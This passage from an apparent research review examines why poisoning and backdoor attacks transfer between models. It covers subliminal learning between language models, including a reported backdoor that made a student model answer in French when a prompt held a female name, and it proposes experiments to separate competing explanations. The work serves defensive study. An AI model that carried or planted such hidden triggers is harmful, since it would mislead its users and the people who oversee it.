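The checkerboard backdoor shows that a pattern can be almost useless for evasion and still work as a poison. A clean network rarely assigned images with the pattern to the attacker's class, but a poisoned ResNet-18 nearly always did. Shared vulnerability between trained models can't explain this, since the clean model was barely vulnerable to the pattern.

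Flatness refers to different losses in evasion and poisoning. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that evasion attacks transferred better when they trained the surrogate with sharpness-aware minimization, which flattens its training loss. They attribute this to better alignment with the input gradients of other trained networks. Adding a penalty on input gradients or on the network's sensitivity to its inputs improved transfer further. The poisons in the work by He and colleagues instead need the attacker's loss to be flat, so the evasion result doesn't support their explanation. Comparing poisons from an ordinary surrogate with poisons from a flatter one would show whether flattening the surrogate's training loss also helps poisons transfer.

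### Subliminal learning and shared weights

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, offers another way to test whether a surrogate and victim need similar weights. A "teacher" language model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, writes data unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on this data acquires the trait. The teacher acts as the surrogate and the student as the victim. The method can also transmit a backdoor. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its number lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and none of those with male names.

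Cloud and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, a small training step on a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights toward the teacher. A simple case shows why. Suppose both models start at $\theta_0$ and the teacher takes a small step $\Delta$ to acquire the trait. Its outputs on any set of inputs then change by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student learns to imitate those outputs under a squared loss, its own step is $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and

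$$\Delta^\top\big(\eta J^\top J\Delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. The shared starting point provides the alignment that a gradient-matching attacker has to create. If the student starts from different weights, its derivatives differ from the teacher's, and the gap between their outputs mostly reflects that difference in weights rather than the trait, so the guarantee no longer holds. For example, Dubiński and colleagues recount that the owl preference passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

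In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer between models that did not share initialization, training data or architecture. They trained students on number lists with many combinations of settings and counted how many acquired a stronger preference than every control student. When teacher and student were the same small model, Pythia-160M or a variant of it, 97% did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. With different initial weights and data order, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, a model family with another architecture, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. In each of the last two comparisons, chance alone would rarely produce a share above about 4%.

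These results are consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient condition for transfer rather than a necessary one, and they don't show that the earlier failures were mistakes. Tang and colleagues used small models without instruction training, and their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that damaged the student's language ability. When the student instead learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names. When the student learned only from the teacher's most likely words, and Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the training loss, almost none of the preference passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

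In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue that shared initialization is necessary because the trait travels through accidental structure in the weights. Adding random noise to the weights made transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. However, they used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student, so the experiment didn't test transfer between models with different weights. Together with Tang and colleagues' results, the experiment suggests that shared weights can greatly strengthen transfer but aren't necessary for it.

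Swapping which model was the teacher and which was the student also changed how much of the preference passed between them. Tang and colleagues compared versions of one model saved at different points in training. They could predict most of the variation in transfer by multiplying a factor for the teacher by a factor for the student and correcting for how close together the two versions were. Poisons might behave similarly. Those built on VGG11 worked far better on ResNet-18 than those built on ResNet-18 did on VGG11, so a good surrogate isn't necessarily a vulnerable victim.

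### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A useful experiment would track poison–target alignment in victims with different architectures while holding learnability constant. Researchers could build many sets of poisons for the same targets and measure learnability as the number of steps a new network of each architecture needs to tell the poisoned images from clean images of the same class. They would then compare sets that are equally easy to learn but differ in how well their parameter gradients align with the target's during the victim's training.

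| Inside the victim | Alignment persists | Alignment disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern is easy to learn | Both views predict success. | Only the shortcut view predicts success. |
| Pattern is hard to learn | Only the alignment view predicts success. | Both views predict failure. |

The test would be most informative for backdoors, where both explanations are plausible. For a backdoor, the target gradient would be an average over images with the trigger. The measurements should be taken before the victim starts giving those images the attacker's label, because its gradients change once the attack has succeeded. They should include the gradients' lengths as well as their directions.

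Some third property could still make poisons both well aligned and effective, which would explain a correlation between the two. To test for causation, a researcher could subtract the component of the poisons' gradient along the target gradient at every step of the victim's training. If the attack then failed even though the victim still learned to recognize the poisoned images, alignment would be necessary for the attack to succeed. If the attack still worked, the victim must have learned the attacker's intended response less directly.

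Experiments on poisons usually change the victim's initial weights and data order together by changing the random seed. To isolate the effect of shared weights, a researcher could follow Tang and colleagues by varying the two separately and giving some victims the surrogate's initial weights. If poisons worked much better on those victims, part of the apparent transfer between identical architectures would depend on shared initial weights, which a real attacker is unlikely to have.

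Evasion and poisoning also need to be compared under the same conditions. For each pair of architectures, a researcher could measure how often evasion attacks and targeted poisons transfer, using the same images, perturbation bound and surrogate, and training every victim from scratch. If the same similarity between models explains both, the pairs where evasion attacks transfer most often should also be the pairs where poisons do.

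Experiments should also train each victim on a poison made without a surrogate, such as the checkerboard. Suppose an optimized backdoor succeeds on 90% of triggered images in one architecture and 45% in another, and the checkerboard's success rate also falls by half. The second architecture may then be harder to poison in general, which could explain the drop even if its difference from the surrogate had no effect.
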